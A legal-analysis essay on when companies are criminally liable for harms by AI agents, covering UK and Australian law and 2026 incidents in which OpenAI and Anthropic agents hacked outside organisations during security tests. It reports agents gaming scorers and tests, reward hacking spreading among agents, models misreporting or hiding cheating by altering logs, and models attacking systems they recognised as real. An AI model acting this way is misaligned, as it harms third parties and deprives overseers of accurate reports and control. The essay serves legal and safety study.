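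Bant gives most weight to how the company set up its operations and what it did when they went wrong, whereas Diamantis begins with the pattern of results. Bant's theory can therefore cover a harm that happened only once, if the design of the system made it likely. Precautions also count in the company's favour from the start, because a firm that tests its agent, reviews the chats and corrects mistakes has a system for selling honestly. The firm's purpose would be much harder to defend if it had seen the 3% error rate and left the agent running because sales were good.

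It is harder to say how much purpose a court can infer from a system that is right 97% of the time. The firm could say that it meant to sell warranties accurately but ran a flawed system. A prosecutor would reply that the firm launched the agent with a known flaw and without the check that would have caught it. This looks like strong evidence of recklessness but weaker evidence of an intent to deceive, and Bant's theory does not remove that difference.

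Australia's federal Criminal Code already has a related rule, which attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that authorised or permitted an offence, even tacitly. Prosecutors can prove authorisation or permission by showing that the board or a high managerial agent was involved, though in the manager's case the company has a defence if it exercised due diligence to prevent the conduct. They can also show that the company had a "corporate culture" that encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law. Culture includes any policy, rule or practice in the relevant part of the company, so the warranty firm's decision to run its agent without review would be relevant evidence.

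The Code is less helpful on the conduct element. It attributes an act to a company if an employee, agent or officer performed it within the scope of their job or authority, and an AI agent is presumably none of these. A prosecutor would have to persuade the court that the software's statements were the company's own, or build the case on human acts such as launching the agent. In Australia, ordinary fraud against customers is mainly a matter for state law, to which the federal culture rules generally do not apply. Even for federal crimes, prosecutors have rarely relied on those rules since they took general effect in 2001, so there is little case law on how a court would apply them to an AI agent.

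## United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026: liability through senior managers

According to Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, the Law Commission in 2022 rejected the Australian approach, which can base a company's guilt on its culture. Parliament kept the identification doctrine's basic idea, that a company is guilty through particular people, and extended it to senior managers.

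### From economic crimes to every crime

From December 26, 2023, section 196 of the 2023 Act made a company guilty of a listed economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager committed it while acting within the "actual or apparent" scope of their authority. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced that section and extended the rule to every offence in UK law from June 29, 2026. Section 196 still governs crimes committed between the two dates. Travers Smith's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) misnumbers section 250 as section 254.

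The common-law test survives alongside the statute, though two barristers at Red Lion Chambers, Leo Seelig and Katie Bacon, consider it "all but extinct" because prosecutors now have an easier route. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* reported on July 20, 2026 that prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version of the statute.

Section 250 has none of the limits that narrow the offence of failing to prevent fraud. It applies to companies of any size, so the start-up with 150 staff and £400 million in the bank can be liable if a senior manager commits the crime. The manager need not have meant to benefit the company. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that a company could therefore be guilty of fraud because a manager stole from it, which is harsher than the American rule. The company also has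 no defence of reasonable procedures.

### Who is a senior manager

Both Acts take their definition of a senior manager from the 2007 manslaughter Act, which requires an "individual" with a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. Job titles and board seats are not decisive. John Varley, who was chief executive of Barclays but not its directing mind, would plainly have qualified, while John Clement, who managed one of Tesco's many shops, probably would not have.

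The cases in between are less clear. The Law Commission gave the example of a company that publishes two newspapers, each of which could be a substantial part of its activities, so the people running either one would count as senior managers. Horder asks why the answer should change if the company owns a string of local papers and each editor does the same job. Similarly, at an AI developer, the head of a small team that tests agents for hacking ability may supervise 2% of the staff, yet decide which agents get internet access. A court could find that the testing is a substantial part of the developer's activities if every release depends on it, but the defence would have a reasonable argument against this.

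An AI agent cannot be a senior manager, because a senior manager must be an "individual", meaning a human being. But with automation, some fairly junior people may count as senior managers. An engineer who sets up and adjusts an agent that handles all of a retailer's refunds is running a large part of the retailer's business without managing anyone.

The manager must also have acted within their actual or apparent authority. Nobody has to have authorised the crime. According to the government's explanatory notes, the act only has to be of a type that the manager was authorised to do or that someone in that position would ordinarily do. The notes give the example of a chief financial officer who lies about the company's finances. Launching an agent would be an act of this kind for most heads of department. A manager who launches one without the safety approval that the board requires would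 probably still be acting within apparent authority. Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026) warns that companies cannot easily rely on internal rules that the manager broke.

Horder criticises this part of the test in *Corporate Criminal Liability Under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025*. Apparent authority comes from contract law, where it protects outsiders who could not know of a private limit on what an agent may agree to. If a board secretly forbids its managing director to order goods worth more than £500, a supplier can still enforce a £600 order. It is hard to see why an outsider's impression should decide whether a company committed a crime. The Law Commission had suggested omitting the requirement and asking only whether the senior manager engaged in, authorised or permitted the conduct.

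### Acts abroad

A company escapes liability under section 250 only if all the conduct that makes up the offence took place outside the UK and the company would not have committed the offence if it had done the same things itself. Baker McKenzie explains that this protects, for example, a foreign company whose manager is subject to UK law abroad only because the manager is a British citizen.

The exemption would give little protection to a foreign developer whose agent attacked a computer in Manchester. The UK's computer-misuse law covers attacks from abroad on computers in the UK, so the company would have committed the offence if it had done the same things itself. The prosecutor would still have to prove that a senior manager was guilty of that offence.

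### Launching an agent despite a warning

A manager who launches an agent after reading a worrying report rarely wants it to commit a crime, so intention is hard to prove. Recklessness, the conscious taking of an unreasonable risk, is easier to prove. Suppose a manager reads that an agent got out of its test environment in three of 60 runs. The manager is probably reckless if they order the next runs without changing anything, but probably not if they first add a second barrier and cut the network connection, even if the agent gets out again.

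Prosecutors can rely on recklessness only where the offence allows it, which limits its use for computer crime. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, the basic hacking offence, the offender must intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers people who recklessly impair a computer, for example by crashing it, but they must still know that the act is unauthorised. A manager who only suspects at launch that an agent may enter other companies' servers does not have that knowledge.

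The manager is more exposed to liability once the agent has entered an outside server. A manager who sees this in the logs and tells the agent to carry on knows that what it does there is unauthorised. If the agent then crashes the server, recklessness about the crash is enough for the offence. A manager who leaves the agent running could argue that doing nothing is not an act, although the offence includes causing an act to be done.

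Running an agent many times could also turn a risk that a manager suspects into a result that the manager knows will happen. In murder cases, English juries may find that a defendant intended a death if the defendant knew that it was virtually certain. A prosecutor could ask a court to reason in the same way about hacking. If an agent breaks into outside computers in 5% of runs, the manager cannot predict what it will do in any one run, but the chance that it never breaks in over 200 runs is about one in 28,500. A manager who knows the 5% figure and orders 200 runs therefore knows that a break-in is practically certain. No court has decided such a case, and the argument works only if the manager has seen a reliable rate.

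Other offences require only recklessness throughout. Someone who recklessly damages another person's property commits criminal damage, so a port manager could be guilty if an agent with several previous near misses drove a crane into a neighbour's warehouse. Damage to data alone does not count. Public nuisance, a statutory offence since 2022, covers recklessly causing serious harm to the public, or a risk of it, without reasonable excuse. It is best known from cases against protesters, but its wording could apply to a manager who releases an agent known to flood other systems with traffic, if the agent then disables a hospital's booking system.

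Section 250 makes the biggest difference for offences of this kind, because section 196 never covered them. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act, the offence in the Law Commission's example of an AI system that writes to investors, can also be committed recklessly. If a senior manager in charge of that system knew it might mislead investors and unreasonably let it write to them, a court could convict both the manager and the company, provided it accepted that the manager had "made" the statements.

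### Deaths

Gross negligence manslaughter requires no guilty state of mind, and Travers Smith suggests that section 250 would let prosecutors convict a company of it without having to show, as the 2007 Act requires, that senior management organised the company's activities badly. Horder gives the example of a safety-conscious ferry company whose senior manager, drunk and tired, presses the wrong button for the bow doors and falls asleep. The company would probably not be guilty under the 2007 Act, but section 250 might make it guilty of manslaughter.

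Section 20 of the 2007 Act, which Travers Smith does not discuss, is an obstacle because it abolished gross negligence manslaughter "in its application to corporations". A prosecutor would argue that section 250 was enacted later and covers any offence a senior manager commits. The company would answer that Parliament does not normally override a specific rule with a general one that does not mention it. Until a court decides, prosecutors would be safer charging the company under the 2007 Act.

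Convicting an individual manager is also harder than the word "negligence" suggests. In 2017 the Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of an optometrist who had not properly examined the backs of a seven-year-old boy's eyes, where there were signs of the condition that later killed him. The judges held that the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have told her. On that reasoning, a manager who skips the test that would have shown a hospital's agent ignoring alarms is legally safer than one who runs the test and launches the agent anyway. Under the 2007 Act, however, a jury can treat the missing test as part of the company's breach.

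### The warranty firm and its head of sales

C, the head of sales, almost certainly counts as a senior manager, because selling warranties is the firm's main business. Launching a sales tool was within C's authority, so the firm is guilty of fraud if C is. This rule has applied to fraud since December 2023, because fraud was on the list of economic crimes. Under the *Tesco* rule, the firm would not have been guilty.

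C's recklessness is not enough, because fraud also requires dishonesty. If C thought that the firm would honour whatever the agent promised, C was probably careless rather than dishonest. If C knew that the claims department would reject those customers' claims and launched the agent anyway to win sales, a jury would have little difficulty finding C dishonest.

Section 250 applies when "a senior manager" commits an offence, so prosecutors still cannot combine what several people knew to establish the offence. Baker McKenzie considers it unclear whether prosecutors must convict the manager before they charge the company, but they would at least have to prove the manager's guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

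If C had forged the test results and approval that the firm's rules required, those rules would probably protect the firm from a conviction for failing to prevent fraud, but the firm would still be guilty of the fraud itself under the senior manager rule. Prosecutors who can prove C's dishonesty would therefore have little reason to charge the lesser offence.

If they cannot prove it, consumer law is a better route. Misleading a consumer is an offence without proof of a guilty mind, but the firm has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The offence is similar to the one in the *Tesco* case, and the failure to act on A's test results would probably defeat the defence.

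### Reasons to act on a warning, and reasons not to get one

The rule gives a senior manager who receives a warning strong reasons to act on it, because ignoring it could get both the manager and the company convicted. It also gives the company a reason to keep warnings from reaching senior managers, much as the old doctrine gave directors a reason not to ask questions.

A board can run a company without reading test reports, but keeping senior managers uninformed is harder, because someone has to decide whether an agent is ready and that person may well be a senior manager. English law also treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as knowledge, so a manager who has guessed what a report says is not protected by refusing to open it. A company that never commissions the report is less exposed to liability, as long as nobody senior suspects that anything is wrong.

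Good systems still lower the chance that a manager commits a crime, and they may persuade prosecutors not to charge the company. Osborne Clarke notes that, under the official guidance for corporate prosecutions, an effective compliance programme, self-reporting and the isolated nature of a crime all weigh against bringing charges. Slaughter and May considers this limited comfort because the protection depends on how aggressively prosecutors use their powers.

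For most of the newly covered crimes, prosecutors cannot offer a deferred prosecution agreement, because Parliament did not extend the list of offences that qualify. Fraud is on the list, but computer misuse, criminal damage and manslaughter are not. If a developer discovers that one of its managers knowingly let an agent stay inside another company's server, prosecutors can therefore only prosecute the developer or take no action.

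That weakens the case for reporting. A court can take up to a third off the fine for an early guilty plea, even if the company waited to be caught. Reporting therefore saves money mainly if it makes a charge less likely, and, as with the American discounts, only if the company is likely enough to be found out anyway.

Horder expects section 196 to create a "perverse incentive" to cover up senior managers' crimes, and the same reasoning applies more widely to section 250. Lawyers at the Red Lion Chambers discussion in July 2026 also thought companies might become more guarded. Victoria Fitzpatrick of the Serious Fraud Office instead expected the rule to improve compliance and training. Without any cases it is hard to know who is right, but Fitzpatrick's argument is more convincing about preventing crimes than about reporting them.

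Horder would prefer an offence of failing to prevent any crime by anyone working for the company, with a defence for good procedures. That would fix much of the incentive problem, because a company that tested its AI agents and reported what it found could be acquitted. But a person would still have to commit the underlying crime, so a company would be no more liable than it is now if its AI agent broke into a server and no human was guilty.

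## 2025 and 2026: what AI agents did, and what their makers knew

During security tests in 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the servers of outside organisations. Nobody at either company is known to have wanted this, so a prosecutor would have to ask what people there knew beforehand, much of which the companies have since published. Researchers had also been measuring how often agents break rules, and their results help show which risks a careful company should expect.

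### Experiments on cheating

Some agents cheat because a person wants them to. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that paid people according to the die roll they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they made the report themselves. Fewer than one in five stayed honest when they could have a machine report for them and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get a false report without asking for one.

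The researchers also found that language models were far more likely than human assistants to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Forbidding the particular kind of cheating made the models less likely to comply, but usually did not stop them altogether.

A prosecutor could cite this study against a manager who told an agent only to maximise sales and denies wanting it to lie. The study shows that people use vague goals in order to cheat, but the prosecutor would still need evidence that this manager did so, such as the manager's messages.

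Agents can also develop deceptive strategies on their own, according to a May 2026 study from New York University's corporate compliance programme, cited in Nair's *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?* In a similar experiment, Eugene Soltes and the AI safety company Andon Labs had 20 commercial models run a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, buying stock and dealing with customers (Harvard Gazette, 2026). Soltes concluded that the agents behaved as short-sightedly as people do under similar constraints. Anthropic has reported that its model Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a business test and justified it, after earlier describing the practice as unethical. Price-fixing between competitors is a federal crime in the United States.

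The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in cybersecurity exercises with clear rules. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the rates over 475 runs of each model ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited, they did not consistently admit cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A company therefore cannot show that it took care merely by asking its agent what it did.

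### How cheating spreads

Companies increasingly run agents in groups. Vaid (2026) tested the effect of this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems that each included a faulty test of their code. An agent could pass that test only by using a trick its instructions forbade. An honest agent could fail the test or report the fault.

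Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to an added sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked better. When nobody objected, a single cheating agent led 61 of 80 others to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

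Models also differed in how they responded to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, it spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that Vaid counted on the second problem cheated.

All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages may not hold for sales or banking. Even so, a test of one agent can greatly understate what a group will do, and a company that tests its agents singly and then deploys hundreds together has not tested how they behave as a group. Vaid's results also suggest some easy precautions, such as choosing a different model, removing a sentence from the instructions or having agents post warnings. A court deciding whether a company was negligent could ask why it had not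 tried them.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test OpenAI was using to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it ran the test in an isolated environment without the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, among other abilities.

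OpenAI published a technical report in August that makes it possible to compare what the agents did with what its staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training and exchanged messages through an internal software service | An internal team saw some of the messages and forbidden internet access |
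| June 26–27 | Took control of the service during an ExploitGym run | Staff traced an alert to the run, and the on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the takeover and shut the service down |
| July 6–7 | | OpenAI told the service's developer about the flaw, added restrictions and restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8–13 | Reached the internet again and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face | Nobody knew about the break-in |
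| July 19–20 | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to the link with Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the company on July 20 |

Hugging Face had discovered the break-in on its own and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. The agents had downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. They had also used people's accounts on four other services. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on July 21 and said it was notifying the owners of the other services.

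Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Forlini's summary in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

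OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. This evidence would help prove what the agents were trying to do. It does not show that anyone at OpenAI shared that aim, since tricking the scorer would have spoiled OpenAI's own test.

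Before the tests restarted on July 7, several groups at OpenAI each knew part of what had happened: agents had reached the internet, passed messages to each other and taken over an internal service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board. Taken together, what the groups knew was a clear warning, but where the law requires one manager to be guilty, a court would have to establish which of the facts that manager knew.

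OpenAI could answer a charge of recklessness by pointing to the barriers it added between July 5 and 7, when it blocked the flaw the agents had used and limited what they could ask the service to do. The agents then escaped through a different flaw that nobody had known about. The June 27 advice to let the run continue and OpenAI's failure to notice the break-in for a week weaken its defence. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

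### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 23 it began the search and stopped all its cybersecurity tests, and by July 24 it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. On July 27 it informed two of the affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, but it could not immediately reach the third. It published an account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30.

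All three happened in exercises that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. Anthropic gave its Claude models a fictional target to break into and told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued after identifying the company as real in its written reasoning. It downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

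Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September it changed its view. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were willing to do harm to finish a task. It calls this willingness "recklessness", a description of the models' behaviour rather than the legal fault element.

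The change affects who is responsible. If the open connection was the whole problem, the fault lies with whoever set up the test and failed to check it, but if the models' tendencies also contributed, the people who trained them and knew about those tendencies may also be at fault. Anthropic had described milder forms of both traits in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. One card reported that Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. But the company's checks before release had not shown that the problem was this severe.

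Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes other warnings. In April the company froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises for faults, including some that rewarded cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed such flags as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the break-ins. It had expanded monitoring of its internal coding agents, but it generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the fact and had paid least attention to tests run by outside partners.

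The first search missed some records. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. By September it had told everyone affected and given METR access for an independent investigation.

### Incidents outside the companies' own security tests

On August 4 AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during an AISI test. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so this was not a repeat of the connection error. The model had no safeguards against cyberattacks during the test.

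On July 18, in a case that did not involve hacking, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and that it never reached the police. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later, and published a report on the case on October 9. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms on a government website that it should have left unsubmitted. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

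The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### What the next company can foresee

A published rate of misconduct helps a prosecutor only if it measures the right risk. AISI's figures, from 7.8% to 14.1%, show how often models broke the rules of an exercise, which usually harms nobody outside it. Break-ins to outside organisations' systems were much rarer, occurring in six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, or about one in 23,500. The rate was presumably higher among the runs that had an open connection, but anyone planning another 141,000 runs under the same conditions should still expect about six more break-ins.

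An earlier incident of the same kind is better evidence of what a company knew. By late May some people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission, whereas Anthropic's staff believed until July that their tests were cut off from it. On those facts Anthropic looks careless at worst, for not checking the connection.

Anthropic would have a harder time defending a repeat. In September it reported that, in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer models did similar things in about 30%. A manager who has read those figures and runs such a test again without checking the connection is aware of a substantial risk.

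Developers can argue that the risk is justified because society needs to know how dangerous a model is before anyone releases it. That is a good reason to run the tests, but not to skip the easy step of checking their internet access first. Anthropic listed checking internet access beforehand and monitoring the tests live among the steps that could have prevented its break-ins.

None of this does much to prove intention, since neither company gained anything from the break-ins, and hacking offences mostly require intention or knowledge.

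One company's disclosure affects other companies' liability. After July 21 a reasonable developer would have checked its own tests, as Anthropic did two days later, so a competitor that never looked would have no excuse against a charge of negligence. Its ignorance could still help against a charge of recklessness. If Anthropic had not searched, its staff would not have known about the January break-in and would have had less to explain if a similar one followed. The company searched and published what it found even though the criminal law gave it little reason to do so.

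Deployers are in a similar position. If the head of sales at the warranty firm claimed that nobody could have expected a sales agent to mislead customers, a prosecutor could cite the published experiments. These would help to show that C should have known, but proving that C did know would require evidence that C had read them or had seen A's test results.

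## July to December 2026: the agent break-ins under existing criminal law

OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually full accounts of how their agents broke into other organisations' computers, including what their staff knew and when. By early December 2026, no prosecutor had announced charges against either company or its staff over the break-ins. Hacking laws in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union punish intentional break-ins, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at either company intended these.

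### Getting in on purpose

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers nearly every computer connected to the internet. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* lists seven kinds of conduct that the Act forbids. The one closest to the Hugging Face break-in is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" and obtaining information from it.

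Most of this offence is easy to prove, because Hugging Face had given no permission and the agents took private code and credentials. The difficulty is the word "intentionally", which Congress substituted for "knowingly" in 1986 to exclude people who entered someone else's computer by mistake or through carelessness. An engineer who accidentally leaves a test connected to the internet fits that description fairly well.

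Federal prosecutors must also follow the Justice Department's policy on charging under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the department last updated in 2022. They may not bring a case of unauthorised access unless the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. They can prove this knowledge from security barriers the defendant got round, written warnings or the defendant's own words.

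OpenAI's staff learned of the Hugging Face break-in about a week after it ended. They presumably knew that OpenAI had no permission to enter those systems, but they did not know that anything was entering them, and what they learned later cannot supply the knowledge they lacked at the time.

As in Britain and the EU, an engineer who sees a break-in happening and lets it continue may be guilty, but one who reads the records a week later is not. The statute does not penalise a company for failing to watch. Companies therefore have little reason to monitor tests live.

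Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline cases of good-faith security research, defined as entering a computer solely to test or fix its security, in a way designed to avoid harm. A test of an AI model's hacking skills does not necessarily meet that definition, and the agents entered Hugging Face to learn how to trick a test. A company that relied on this exception would also have to say that it meant to enter the computer, which it most needs to deny.

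### The worm that spread too fast

Courts have dealt before with software that did more than its maker expected. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to show how weak network security was. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that other programmers would defeat it by making their machines falsely report one, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported a copy. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each computer. Copies piled up until computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

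A jury convicted Morris, and the court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. He appealed, arguing that he had not meant to stop anyone using their computers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, so prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the damage.

Congress has since divided the damage offence into several versions. One version, according to the official text on govinfo, covers a defendant who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note by lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argues that this version could cover AI developers. A company that switches off a capable model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it connected to the outside world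 has arguably disregarded a known risk. The note cites *Morris* and a 2021 case in which a judge let a car owner sue Porsche over unintended damage from a remote software update.

In both cases, though, a person meant to access the computers. Morris designed his worm to guess passwords and enter machines where he had no account, and Porsche meant to send its update to the cars. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, requires prosecutors to prove intentional unauthorised access as well as recklessness, so recklessness about whether an agent will escape is not enough. If someone at Anthropic had intended Claude Opus 4.7's break-in, that person could have been guilty over the records it deleted, even if they had not expected the deletion.

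*Morris* is more useful to prosecutors on the question of the agent's independence. Morris was convicted even though he did not choose each computer that his worm entered. An engineer who releases an agent in order to break into outsiders' computers likewise could not escape liability by arguing that the agent picked the victims.

A prosecutor might also point out that Anthropic's staff did want Claude to break into a computer, the fictional target in the exercise. Criminal law sometimes transfers an intention from one victim to another, so someone who shoots at one man and kills a bystander is guilty of murder. But the original intention has to be criminal, and attacking a practice target with its owner's permission is lawful.

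### If an employee had done it

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI would produce a document that reads "like a criminal indictment", complete with a confession. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the remark alongside other lawyers' views.

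Evidence from the same hearing supports Ohm's account of what the agents did. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agents that cheated then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. Juries readily infer that people who hide what they did knew it was wrong.

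Even if the hackers had been human, prosecutors would have to show that they meant at least partly to benefit OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that hackers who cheated on its test were working against it. That argument would probably fail, because courts require little proof of that intent. In the Portland hotel case, the employer was guilty even though its purchasing agent had acted out of anger.

Ohm's substitution works because it changes the fact that determines guilt. The law attributes an employee's intention to the company but has no rule for attributing an AI agent's. Ohm accepts that criminal statutes based on human intent are hard to apply to autonomous systems, and has urged Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Such a rule would cover the Hugging Face break-in only if Congress counted a platform that hosts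 AI models as critical infrastructure.

Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the present statute. Bailey helped to develop the policy of not prosecuting good-faith researchers, so his view is a good guide to how federal prosecutors are likely to think. He also doubted that amending the statute would help, since such laws are meant to be neutral between technologies. But the present statute is neutral only in its wording, as Ohm's substitution shows.

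### Whether the next break-in is a knowing one

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents committed a break-in could say it had not known they could, and that any later break-in is at least "knowing". More cases have followed. By late September Meta had disclosed that one of its models got onto the internet through a configuration error and hacked another company, and Google had reported something similar, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story.

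The CFAA's wording is one obstacle, because Congress deliberately chose a stricter word than "knowingly" for this kind of access. Kajunju's argument fits California's hacking law better, because that law punishes anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer and takes data without permission.

Another obstacle is the difference between knowing that agents can break in and knowing that one is doing so. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, about one break-in in 23,500 runs, someone who starts a single run has good reason to expect none. Someone who starts 141,000 has only about one chance in 400 of avoiding a break-in, and can fairly be said to know that one will occur. But these odds hold only if conditions stay the same, and the old rate is a poor guide to the next test once a company has cut the internet connection. Kajunju's argument therefore works best against a company that keeps running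 large numbers of tests and changes nothing.

Federal courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case in which it borrowed the idea from criminal law. A manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court said that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) applies the idea to companies that deploy capable agents and deliberately avoid asking how they get results.

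The facts OpenAI has disclosed do not fit this definition well, because its on-call staff looked at the June alert and misjudged it. The result would be different if a manager had switched off the logging because the logs kept showing agents on the internet. Even then, wilful blindness can substitute only for knowledge, and prosecutors would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

Pooling what employees knew, as the court allowed against the Bank of New England, would give prosecutors strong evidence that OpenAI knew its agents could escape, because different groups at the company had seen warnings before the tests restarted. It would not show that OpenAI knew the agents were inside Hugging Face, because pooling only combines what employees knew, and no employee knew that.

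### When the owner objects

The warranty firm's agent misled customers but never entered anyone's computer without permission. Suppose it now looks for sales leads, finds some passwords online and uses them to log in to a rival's customer database. If nobody at the firm knows, nobody has committed a hacking offence. Then the rival's lawyers send a letter demanding that it stop. B, the operations manager, reads the letter but leaves the agent running because the leads are good. B now knows that the access is unauthorised and wants it to continue. B is probably guilty, and so is the firm under respondeat superior.

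Amazon has relied on similar facts in a civil case against Perplexity, whose AI browser, Comet, logged in to Amazon customers' accounts with their permission and shopped for them. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and alleges that Comet carried on. A judge found Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered Perplexity to stop, but the order is on hold during an appeal. The judge focused on Amazon's withdrawal of its permission and did not ask whether a person had directed each visit. Federal prosecutors may also treat a clear written demand to stop as ending a person's authorisation.

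A letter from the victim can therefore prove what months of internal test results may not. But the victim can only write one after noticing the break-in, and two of the organisations that Claude entered did not notice.

### British and European hacking offences

British and EU law leave much the same gap, although they divide the offences differently.

| Offence | Fault required for the access or act | Fault required for the damage |
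|---|---|---|
| US, obtaining information | Intentional access | No damage required |
| US, reckless damage | Intentional access | Recklessness |
| UK, unauthorised access (section 1) | Intention to gain access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | No damage required |
| UK, impairing a computer (section 3) | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness |
| EU, illegal access | Intentional access | No damage required |
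| EU, interfering with systems or data | Intentional act | Intention |

Recklessness is enough for the damage in some of these offences, but in none of them is it enough for the access.

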